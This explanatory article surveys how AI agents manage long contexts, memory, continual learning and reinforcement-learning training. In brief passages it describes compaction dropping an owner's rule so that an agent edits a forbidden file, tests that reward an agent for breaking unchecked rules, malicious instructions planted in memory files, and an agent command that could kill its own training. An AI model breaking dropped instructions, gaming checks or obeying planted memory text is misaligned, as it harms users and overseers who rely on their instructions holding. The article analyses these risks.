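The simplest method is to delete old tool results. The harness replaces the output with a short note but keeps the call, so the record still shows, for example, that the agent opened a file. According to Salle and colleagues, Anthropic reported that this alone improved performance on its internal search test by 29%. Lindenbauer and colleagues found in 2025 that it worked as well as summaries on software repairs, at lower cost.

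Most coding harnesses also use compaction, which summarizes the record, usually once it fills about 90% to 95% of the window. The model normally writes the summary. The agent can also write notes to a file, which may outlast the task, or hand a sub-task to a sub-agent with an empty window.

A summary can leave out the wrong things. Suppose the shop's owner began by saying that the agent must not edit the order file, because an accountant uses it too. After 100 steps, compaction might have this effect:

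| In the record | In the summary | Can the agent get it back? |
|---|---|---|
| The March totals are too high | Kept | Not needed |
| The new refund line in the program | "Refund fix done" | Yes, by opening the program |
| The error message from the yearly report | Left out | Yes, by running the report again |
| Why a duplicated order isn't the cause | Left out | Yes, by repeating the search |
| Don't edit the order file | Left out | No, unless the owner repeats it |

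The agent still has to repair the yearly report. Making every refund negative in the order file now looks like a quick solution, and the new context contains no reason to avoid it. That change would correct the totals but make the accountant's figures wrong.

### What compaction costs in practice

Salle and colleagues found this pattern in real runs. They gave agents three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. All agents used the same harness, which was set to start compaction at between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest setting, the GPT models summarised their work 15 to 28 times per run.

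When compaction started made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on the research papers with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction started at 260,000 tokens or later. No other method beat the model's own plain summary. Removing the model's reasoning before it wrote the summary lowered GPT-5.4's score on the papers from 0.59 to 0.43 but didn't lower Claude Opus 4.6's, so a method that suits one model may not suit another.

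The summaries did lose rules. ProgramBench forbids copying the original program, using the internet and wrapping the original in new code. On average, the summary was missing about one of these three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth. In real conversations between users and coding agents, summaries dropped instructions on how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build.

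These figures come from a few tasks with two runs per setting, and another language model judged which rules were missing. The agent also doesn't necessarily break a rule that is missing. Still, the results explain how scores can hold steady while instructions disappear. The tests measure progress, which the agent can recover from its files. Salle and colleagues therefore call such benchmarks compaction-friendly.

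Saving a full copy of the old record doesn't solve the problem by itself. When the harness wrote one to disk and gave its location in the summary, no model clearly improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 on the papers. An agent has little reason to search the copy for a rule that the summary doesn't mention. A harness could instead keep the user's messages word for word, which takes few tokens because most of the record is tool results and model output.

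Other designs compress the record in smaller pieces. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the agent opens a branch for a sub-task and replaces the branch with a short result when the sub-task is finished. On coding and web research, these agents matched or beat agents with larger windows. The agent in *AgentFold* (2025) decides whether to condense one step or merge a long stretch of work, and can continue for hundreds of steps. *ReFold* (2026) keeps the full history outside the window so that it can restore any part it has removed.

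### Training a model to summarise its own work

The quality of the summary affects whether the agent succeeds. In *CompactionRL* (2026), Li, Hou and colleagues used GLM-4.7-Flash for every software repair and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. The success rate was 49.0% with the weakest summariser, 50.5% when GLM-4.7-Flash summarised its own work, and 55.5% with the best summariser. The gap between best and worst is 13 of 200 tasks, so chance may account for part of it.

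The researchers then trained models both to repair code and to summarize their own work. During reinforcement learning, the model works until its context window is nearly full, writes a summary, and continues from the summary and its last two steps. If the final repair passes the tests, the reward applies to the summaries as well as the actions, so nobody has to define what a good summary contains.

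GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, fits this poorly because it has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, and compaction makes the attempts differ even more in duration. Li and colleagues therefore used PPO, with one attempt per task. They also had to correct for time. The training program handles each stretch between summaries separately, which would make the final reward seem to follow directly after an early summary. They multiply the advantage of segment $s$ by a discount for the $N_{>s}$ tokens that the model still had to write after it:

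$$\hat{A}_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}} A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

If $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.9999 and 10,000 tokens follow, the factor is 0.37.

After training, GLM-4.7-Flash solved 56.0% of the software repairs and 20.2% of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, up 5.5 and 6.7 points from its scores with compaction before this training. The larger GLM-4.5-Air gained 6.6 and 4.9 points. Some of the improvement may come from better coding, which the training also practises. GLM-5.2 was trained with the method too, and Salle and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a code editor, also trains its Composer model with its own summaries.

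A single final reward is a poor measure of any one summary, because many later actions also affect the result. *RECAP* (2026) therefore adds a separate signal for the effect of each compaction. Small models may not yet benefit from such training. A case study in *ACM* (2026) with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that better context management has a measurable effect only once a model can keep working through long, hard tasks.

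Training on task success also can't teach a model to preserve a rule that the test doesn't check. If the shop's test checks only the printed totals, an agent that drops the owner's instruction and edits the order file gets the full reward.

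## Memory and learning from one task to the next

Compaction helps an agent finish one task. When the shop's owner comes back in June with a fault in the yearly report, the agent starts with a new record, and the March repair did not itself change the model's weights. Experience from March can reach the new task in two ways. The agent may have saved it as text outside the model, which the harness can add to the new record, or further training on it may have changed the model's weights.

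Continual learning means acquiring lasting knowledge or skill after deployment without losing earlier abilities. Today's products rely on stored notes. *Teaching AI to learn*, a news article in Transformer, explains that developers freeze a model's weights when they release it, and that a chatbot which seems to remember its user is reading notes from a separate database.

### Writing, storing, retrieving and revising

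At the end of the March repair, the harness can prompt the model to write down anything that may be useful later. A good note might be "orders.csv stores refunds as positive amounts. Don't edit this file, because the accountant uses it." This records the fact and the rule without the hundred steps around them.

A small memory can be a plain file that the harness puts into every prompt. A larger one needs retrieval. A separate network, the embedding model, turns each note into a list of numbers $m$, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The harness does the same with the current task to get $q$, and adds the notes with the highest similarity to the prompt:

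$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert\, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Searching notes by similarity doesn't always find the most useful ones. A search for "yearly report shows the wrong tax" may miss a useful note about the accountant that mentions neither reports nor tax. Rules that always apply are therefore safer in a file that the harness always loads, such as `CLAUDE.md` in Claude Code or `AGENTS.md` in Codex.

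Notes also go out of date. Suppose the shop gets a new till in May that stores refunds as negative amounts. The repaired program subtracts them, which raises the total again. An agent that relies on its March note has no reason to suspect the refunds, so the note is worse than having none. Revising notes can also lose information, just as compaction summaries do. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) studies this in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores, with a memory that GPT-5-nano rewrites up to 100 times.

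### Reflexion and Voyager

Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, stores lessons from failed attempts. After a failure, the model receives a record of the attempt and its result, and writes a few sentences on what went wrong. These sentences go into the prompt for its next attempt. In ALFWorld, a ReAct agent with these lessons completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 attempts, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than without them. On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, Reflexion with GPT-4 solved 91% of the problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

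These lessons mostly helped with another attempt at the same task. *CLIN*, a later agent, keeps a lasting text memory of causes and effects, which it updates after every attempt. It beat Reflexion by 23 points on ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments. On new tasks, this memory raised CLIN's first-attempt score by 13 points.

Voyager, also from 2023, stores programs instead of advice. It played Minecraft by having GPT-4 write short JavaScript programs for goals such as making a pickaxe. After each program ran in the game, Voyager called GPT-4 again to judge whether the program had reached its goal. If so, Voyager added it to a library with a description used to retrieve it, and later programs could call it. Voyager obtained 3.3 times as many different items as the best earlier agent and reached some milestones up to 15 times faster. In a new world with unfamiliar goals, it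 used the library to complete every test task, while the other agents completed none within 50 rounds.

Agent skills, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, work similarly. A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The harness initially loads only the name and a short description, and the model opens the rest when a task requires it, so a large library takes up few tokens.

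A skill that works for one kind of task can hurt on another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) tests this on 12 rounds of code repair. The agent accepts new skills only after they pass execution tests, and retrieves them only for the family of tasks they came from. With the same set of skills, restricting retrieval raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Across 27 further streams of tasks, restricted retrieval scored 0.063 above a memory shared by all tasks and 0.055 above an agent that never updated its memory, so the shared memory was no better than no updates. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, 2026), a technical report from the company RELAI, likewise found that improvements to an agent added up only when the process also checked for damage to earlier abilities.

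### Deciding what to write down

Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian news article, describes an experiment on memory that Anthropic published in November 2026. Two Claude models played Pokémon Red, where the player earns badges by beating gym leaders, and each had a folder for its notes.

| After about 10,000 steps | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Fable 5 |
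|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Characters of notes | Nearly 1 million | About 43,000 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 often opened a new file for each battle, object or character. Many entries soon went out of date, and at one point Sonnet spent 17 steps creating and deleting files without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out of its notes anything it could read off the screen, such as its money, and recorded the strategies it had tried and the rules it had set itself. It's also a much stronger model, so better notes can't account for the whole difference in badges.

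Anthropic also tested a form of revision it calls dreaming, in which the model compares its notes with the full log between sessions and corrects them. In one run, Claude had to cross a cave system from west to east. Its notes wrongly placed a building near the western entrance on the eastern side, so each time it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed. It fell off the same one-way ledge three times, then walked back to the previous town. After dreaming corrected the note, Claude returned to the cave and reached the city beyond it in just under 2,000 steps. This is one example from one game, and the correction worked because the log contained the evidence. Dreaming can't correct a note if the log doesn't include the evidence, for example when the owner changed a rule last week and the change wasn't logged.

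### Measuring whether experience helps

An agent that does better on its tenth task than on its first may have learned something, or the tenth task may be easier. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice. In the stateful run it keeps its experience from earlier tasks, and in the stateless run it meets every task fresh. The gain on task $t$ is the difference between the rewards, and the researchers divide the average gain by the room for improvement:

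$$g_t = r_t^{\text{stateful}} - r_t^{\text{stateless}}, \qquad \hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\text{stateful}} - \bar{r}^{\text{stateless}}}{r_{\max} - \bar{r}^{\text{stateless}}}$$

If an agent scores 0.40 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, then $\hat{g} = 0.15/0.60 = 25\%$.

The benchmark has six sequences of related tasks, each with a hidden regularity that the model can't have learned in training. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have cryptic names. Prices are in cents for some product groups and in dollars for others. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused, so it benefits from remembering what the tables contain. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, which makes some of what the agent remembers wrong. In another sequence,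 the agent maps radio transmitters over 90 scans and has to remember the ones that have stopped transmitting.

The researchers measure forgetting at the points where a task sequence changes. They use the gain on the first task after a change to measure stability, or how much useful knowledge survives, and the gain on the tasks that follow to measure plasticity, or how fast the system adapts.

*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the order of tasks. In its compositional streams, an earlier task contains a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a workflow that a later one needs. Its naive streams come with no guarantee that anything is reusable. Results on the naive streams barely separated good memory designs from bad ones, while results on the compositional streams clearly showed which designs picked up new knowledge. If an agent learns nothing from a naive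 stream, the reason may be that the stream contained nothing to learn.

### Full histories against memory systems

Continual Learning Bench compared several ways for a model to retain experience from one task to the next. The simplest is in-context learning, where the prompt contains the model's whole history. In another, the model keeps its own notes in a notepad. Mem0 automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE updates a playbook of advice after each task.

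| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Full history | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% | $7.6 |
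| Full history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | $15.2 |

No memory system clearly beat keeping the full history in the tests by Asawa and colleagues. They conclude that a plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems, but that is a little too strong, since Mem0 equals the full history on GPT-5.4 and Claude Code is within the margin of error of the best result. The test sequences also favour the full history because they have only tens of tasks each, whereas an agent that works in the shop for a year can't keep everything.

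The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement. Learning was clearest in sales prediction and the radio scans, and almost absent in poker, software work and epidemiology. Agents often kept early wrong beliefs after feedback contradicted them. Sonnet 4.6 with the notepad was the most stable system but adapted slowly. GPT-5.4 with its full history adapted within a phase but carried almost nothing over to the next.

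Shu and colleagues also found limited gains on naive streams and on new tasks, and memory sometimes made the agent worse. In *ContinualSkillBench*, however, which has five domains of 100 linked subtasks each, working through the subtasks in order generally helped, though the gains varied widely by model and domain. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) extends this kind of test to sequences of machine-learning research tasks.

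### Why new training damages old knowledge

Changing the weights would spare the agent from having to find and read its notes. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys earlier abilities. A model with two weights is enough to produce it. Let the model compute

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Task A has the input $(1, 1)$ and the target 2, and training has set both weights to 1. Task B has the input $(1, 0)$ and the target 3. Since $x_2$ is zero in task B, training on B changes only $w_1$, which rises to 3. The model now solves B but outputs 4 on task A. The weights $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$ would solve both tasks, but training on B alone never reaches them.

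Large models have the same problem because many pieces of knowledge share the same weights. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* groups the remedies into three kinds. One is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones and so requires keeping or regenerating old data. In the toy model, replay would lead training to the shared solution.

Regularisation discourages changes to important weights. Elastic weight consolidation, which DeepMind published in 2017, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

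$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^A)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^A$ is the value of weight $i$ after task A, and $F_i$ estimates how much task A depends on that weight. Raising $\lambda$ helps the model keep its old abilities but limits new learning, which is known as the trade-off between stability and plasticity.

The third remedy adds new weights. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W' = W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have width 8, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the product restores the original model exactly. The news site Transformer compares these additions to sticky notes in a cookbook, which suit small changes but won't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

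### Test-time training

In test-time training, the model's weights change while it is in use. Akyürek and colleagues applied it in 2024 to the original ARC puzzles, in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, their program made practice problems from the given examples, trained a LoRA adapter on them and then answered. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles this way.

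Other researchers build the updates into the network. Sun and colleagues replaced the fixed-size state of a recurrent layer with a small model, whose weights $W$ take a training step on each new token:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell(W_{t-1}; x_t)$$

The loss $\ell$ is large when the small model predicts badly, so unexpected input changes the model most. The tests used models with up to 1.3 billion weights. A 2025 version by Tandon and colleagues reached 3 billion weights and ran 2.7 times as fast as ordinary attention at 128,000 tokens.

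These methods do not yet provide memory from one task to the next. The puzzle solver starts again from the original weights for every puzzle, and the layers reset for each new text. They show that a model can store information in its weights during use, but because they reset, they leave open what happens after a thousand such changes.

### Nested Learning and Hope

In an ordinary transformer, attention takes in new information at every token but loses it when the context ends. The feedforward layers, which hold most of the learned knowledge, never change after training. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) propose adding parts that learn at speeds between these two extremes. They treat a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own update rate.

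The Hope prototype has a chain of feedforward blocks that update at different rates. One block might update every thousand tokens and the next every ten thousand. The fast blocks absorb recent material, and the slow ones change too rarely for a single text to overwrite much. VentureBeat notes that Titans, an earlier Google design on which Hope builds, had only two update speeds.

The Decoder's *Google's Nested Learning aims to stop LLMs from catastrophic forgetting* reports tests of Hope at sizes from 340 million to 1.3 billion weights. The largest version, trained on 100 billion tokens, did slightly better than a standard transformer and several recurrent designs on language and reasoning tests. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the idea wasn't new and that Google was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali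 Behrouz, the lead researcher, also doubted that it would be enough for continual learning.

### Google's sleep framework

Updating a model's blocks at different speeds only delays forgetting, because even a slow block eventually overwrites what it stored. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds periods in which the model takes no new input and reorganises what it has learned. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented the method to a wider audience in October 2026.

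The first stage of sleep, consolidation, runs whenever a fast block is about to update.

1. The program calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It activates a small set of unused weights, a low-rank expert similar to a LoRA adapter, in the next slower block.
3. The model as it was before the update acts as the teacher. The student has the fast block's new weights and the new expert. Training changes only the expert, until the student's output matches the teacher's.
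4. The program applies the update and clears any experts that the fast block had received earlier, so that it can use them again.

In the second stage, called dreaming, the model writes its own training texts. Random experts take part to mix knowledge from different subjects. The program selects promising texts, fine-tunes separate copies of the model on them, and rewards the texts that improve a copy's performance. Dreaming builds on SEAL, a 2025 method from MIT.

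In one test, the model had to answer questions about passages it had been trained on but could no longer see.

| Correct answers, in % | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep, four memory speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |

Training on the raw passages hardly helped. Most of the improvement came from dreaming. SEAL had already achieved most of that gain, so the new framework adds two or three points here.

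Consolidation mattered more in a translation test with Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from the models' pretraining. With ordinary in-context learning, a model that learned both languages in sequence lost most of its gains. With three consolidation stages, Hope nearly matched its results from learning each language alone, though the sequence contained only two languages. On a set of ARC puzzles, Sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%, but only eight puzzles were held out for testing, and the researchers had removed puzzles that the model couldn't solve under standard settings.

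The base models had between 1 and 8 billion weights, far fewer than the leading products. According to Google's post, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*, sleep works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people, so the model doesn't control its own design. It is unclear how long the spare capacity lasts, since the slowest block has no slower one to pass its contents to.

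### Is missing continual learning a bottleneck?

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" that would take more than a few years to solve. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed. In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the problem might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reports all four statements.

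They partly disagree about what would count as a solution. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel gives an argument against his own view. New employees often need six months to become useful, but if six months of work fitted into a model's context window, its weights might never have to change.

An agent that produces 500,000 tokens per working day accumulates about 60 million in six months, roughly sixty times what the largest common context windows hold. A cache as compact as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's would store them in about 56 gigabytes, which fits on one chip. Storing such a long history may therefore be easier than getting models to use it well. Models already use a million tokens much less well than 100,000, and in Continual Learning Bench they missed three quarters of the possible gain with far shorter histories.

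Those results support Patel and Sutskever's claim that something important is missing. They don't show that this gap holds back progress in general, because agents with frozen weights have improved enormously on single long tasks. They also don't show that the fix must be in the weights, because the benchmark tested no method that changes them, and Google hasn't reported how Sleep performs on it.

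The best evidence for Amodei's view is that newer models take much better notes, as in the Pokémon experiment. But a stronger model doesn't always learn more from experience. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than half as much as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash from the same kind of history. Douglas's forecast looks wrong on the published evidence, because 2026 is nearly over and weight updates have been demonstrated only on small models. Anthropic may have results it hasn't released, though.

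Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik made a more radical proposal in March 2026. They want one system that learns by observing, as LeCun's predictive architecture is meant to, another that learns by acting, and a third that decides when to use each. This addresses a weakness Liu points out in every current method, including Nested Learning, which is that people still choose the data. A human-level learner, he says, would have to collect its own and work out what problem it was solving. An agent that holds on to a refuted belief also lacks good control over when to learn. But the proposal is a design, with no benchmark results comparable to those above, and several learning systems running together may be hard to debug because, as Liu says of such arrangements, "you don't really know who's making the mistakes."

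### Testing a model that keeps changing

Developers test a model before release and assume that the results still apply afterwards. The computer scientist Yejin Choi warned in January 2026 that if a model's weights change in use, "all the safety tests that we did previously may not be valid anymore." Gabe Goodhart of IBM adds that a model that learns from its users could behave differently for each one. Users could also train it badly on purpose.

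Text memory has a milder form of this problem. The March note changes what the agent does in June, and a malicious instruction that gets into a memory file can affect every later session. But the owner can read the file, delete a line and run the agent again without it, which nobody can do with a fact spread over millions of weights. Separate adapters and scheduled sleep reduce this difference, because a developer can save a copy before each update, repeat the tests afterwards and restore the copy if they fail. A shared model needs one extra round of tests per update, but if each customer has a separately trained model, every one of those models needs its own round.

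## Training agents by trial and error in environments

Developers freeze a model's weights at release, so before then an agent has to learn working habits such as reading a file before editing it and rerunning the tests after a change. In the reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1, the model got a score after each answer to a question. To teach an agent these habits, developers instead have the model practise whole tasks, in which it acts, reads the result and acts again, perhaps hundreds of times, before it gets a score.

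### One training step in the shop

Suppose the shop's report program is in a public code repository, and a programmer once fixed its refund error and added tests for it. The owner's complaint, the faulty version and the tests then make up a training task. One step of training on this task might go like this.

1. The training system copies the faulty version into a container, an isolated space with its own files, and gives the agent the owner's complaint but not the tests.
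2. It does this 16 times. In each container, the same model works through the usual loop until it finishes or reaches a limit on turns.
3. The system runs the tests on each changed program. Some of them failed on the faulty version and should now pass, and others passed before and should still pass. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
4. If four of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure an advantage of −0.25.
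5. The system adjusts the weights so that what the model wrote in the successful attempts becomes more likely, and what it wrote in the failed ones less likely.

*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on one of its open models, describes software training along these lines, including the all-or-nothing reward. The two kinds of test come from *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, which also subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation as GRPO does. Leaving aside corrections for outdated weights, the update over $K$ attempts follows

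$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(r_i - \bar r)\sum_t m_{i,t}\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t})\right]$$

The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for all others. In the shop's record, entries 7, 8 and 10 count in training, but entry 9, which contains the rows from the order file, does not. The model still reads those rows, but if they counted, every success would also make the model more likely to invent such rows itself.

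Every attempt needs a running environment, which can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Z.ai leaves out attempts in which the container crashed. If more than half of the attempts in a group remain, it repeats valid ones to fill the gaps; otherwise, it drops the group. NVIDIA guards against failures that the agent itself could cause. Its containers share an operating-system kernel with the training programs, so an agent that issued a command to kill running processes could have stopped its own training. The system blocks such commands and returns an error message with a safer alternative.

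### Tasks that take hours

*QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Alibaba trains its Qwen models to build whole software repositories from written descriptions. Attempts by the smaller of two models took 1.93 hours on average, and the slowest of the 16 attempts at each task averaged 2.96 hours. One slow attempt can hold up the other 15 because the advantage depends on the group's mean reward.

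Meanwhile, expensive GPUs sit idle. Training systems commonly either reserve some GPUs for running attempts and the rest for training, or switch all of them between the two tasks. QwenGyre moves small groups of GPUs to training as attempts finish, while the rest keep running the unfinished ones. With this method, 48 updates to Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion weights, took 75 hours, compared with 91 hours when all GPUs switched together and 135 with a fixed division. By Alibaba's own measurement, the model's score on NL2RepoBench, a test of building repositories, rose from 52.5% to 58.5%, though the model had practised this kind of task. Even at the fastest of these speeds, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would take almost two years, so a model gets far fewer updates from long tasks than from mathematics problems.

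QwenGyre scores whatever work exists when an attempt runs out of time, because an unfinished attempt may still have built half the repository. Scoring all unfinished attempts as zero would hide the differences between them. If the scoring program fails and retries don't help, the system leaves the attempt out rather than counting the missing score as zero.

Long attempts may also still be running when the model's weights are updated. In *Nemotron 3 Super*, an attempt can switch to the new weights partway through, so one trajectory may contain text from different versions of the model. NVIDIA keeps the version generating text at most one step behind the latest. Z.ai discards an attempt if its oldest part comes from a version that is too far out of date.

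With compaction or sub-agents, a single attempt consists of several texts. If each text counted equally, attempts with many sub-agents would dominate the update, so Wang and colleagues average within each attempt first. They also train on at most five texts per attempt, starting with the main agent's. Using only one text lowered the training scores, while using five worked as well as using all of them and took a quarter less computing time.

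### Dividing the credit

When the only reward comes at the end of an attempt, every token the model wrote in that attempt gets the same advantage, as *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (Cui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes for GRPO. Undeserved credit for a pointless tool call therefore averages out only slowly. If a bad call lowers the chance of success from 50% to 49%, it takes about 20,000 attempts with the call and another 20,000 without it to distinguish the effect from random variation. Alibaba's 48 updates used about 25,000 attempts in total.

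One remedy is PPO, which trains a second network to predict the reward, so that a step can be credited when it raises the prediction. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) used PPO for this reason to train an agent that searches the web and writes long reports.

NVIDIA's model learned from single turns through a method called PivotRL. The method picks out turns in an expert's trajectories where the model's next action is uncertain, and rewards the model for an action similar to the expert's. At the turn where the expert printed some refund rows, any command that shows refund rows could earn credit. This takes much less computation than complete attempts because the rest of the task doesn't have to be run. But a good action unlike the expert's may earn nothing. *Nemotron 3 Super* reports that the method greatly improved efficiency without the damage to other skills that fine-tuning on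 the same trajectories causes. It leaves the details to a separate paper.

Cursor's coding model Composer 2.5, released on 18 May 2026 (The Indian Express, 2026), learned partly from written hints. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a model that calls a tool which doesn't exist, gets an error message and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. Because the one mistake hardly affects the final reward, the training program returns to that turn, inserts a reminder listing the available tools, and computes the model's probabilities again. The model with the reminder acts as a teacher for the same model without it, the student. For that turn only, training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, while the ordinary reward still applies to the whole attempt.

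Cursor publishes no formula. In the form of distillation that *GLM-5* uses for another purpose, the advantage of a token $y_t$ would be

$$\hat A_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{record}, \text{hint})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid \text{record})}$$

If the hint lowers the probability of the wrong tool's name from 0.30 to 0.03, that name gets an advantage of $\log 0.1 = -2.3$ at the point where the mistake occurred. The method can only teach what the model already does when given a hint, and it needs a way to find the faulty turn and supply a suitable hint. Cursor applied it to coding style and communication as well as tool errors. The announcement doesn't compare training with and without hints, so it's unclear how much of Composer's improvement came from them.

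### Where the environments come from

A model needs thousands of tasks to practise on, each with a starting state and a way to check the result. For coding tasks, Z.ai collected real bug reports and the changes that fixed them. An automated pipeline installed each project's dependencies, worked out how to run its tests and identified which tests the change had fixed. The pipeline produced more than 10,000 environments in nine programming languages. For command-line tasks, language models drafted the assignment, one agent built the container and the tests, and another refined the result and looked for shortcuts. For web research, Z.ai generated questions from a graph of facts drawn from over two million pages, and threw out any question that a model without tools answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

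Cursor also makes tasks by having an agent delete one feature from a working program that has many tests, without breaking the rest. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the tests for it supply the reward. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Cursor keeps creating harder tasks during training because the model learns to solve most of the earlier ones.

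The variety of environments matters as well as their number. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists 21 environments, including mathematics, safety, puzzles and command-line work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, puts the total number of attempts at 1.2 million. Training in all the environments at once brought steady gains, while training in only one caused severe losses on other benchmarks. Software engineering still had a separate stage because its attempts are so slow that they would hold up the rest.

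A model can also become too dependent on one harness. NVIDIA therefore trained its model with tools in the formats of Claude Code and Codex as well as those of OpenHands, the open harness that ran the training. Even so, the finished model solved 60.5% of a set of software repairs in OpenHands and 53.7% with Codex. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes training a larger model with a wider range of harnesses for the same reason. Some environments are simulations. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) reports that practice with a simulated MCP server raised a smaller model's score on MCP-Atlas, a test of tool use, from 48 to 56.

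This training can take more computation than training the original model did. Cursor's Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both build on Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5. The Indian Express quotes a Cursor executive as saying that only about a quarter of the computation used to train the final Composer 2 model came from Kimi.

### Examples before practice

Developers of leading agents mostly keep their training data secret. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenThoughts-Agent* that even DeepSeek-V4's report, at over 50 pages, covers its training data in two paragraphs. They ran more than 100 experiments to find out which example trajectories make good training material, and released everything.

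In their main result, which used imitation alone, fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 100,000 trajectories raised its average over seven agent benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The choice of tasks made the largest difference. A smaller model trained on 10,000 examples from the best of 95 task sources scored 32% on a set of software repairs, while the same number from the worst source gave a score of 0%. Of the five models they tried as teachers, GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest, but its trajectories were the least useful for training, behind even those from GLM-4.7, an older and weaker model. This may be because OpenAI hides most of its models' reasoning, leaving the student less to learn from, but that is a guess.

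Raoof and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, though only for models with 8 billion weights.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average on three coding benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.6% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 15.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 21.7% |

The untrained model completes so few tasks that most groups of attempts contain no success to reinforce. Training on examples first helps it succeed often enough for trial-and-error training to begin. R1-Zero could skip this stage because its much larger base model could already solve some of the training problems.

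The best practice tasks were, surprisingly, short programming puzzles in which the model writes a single function, with no repository to explore. Training on them raised its score on repairs in real repositories from 24% to 36%. According to Raoof and colleagues, the model replaced long loops of thinking and looking around with a brief search, a change and a submission. If so, the gain came more from learning to finish its work than from new programming skill. It is not yet known whether larger models would gain as much.

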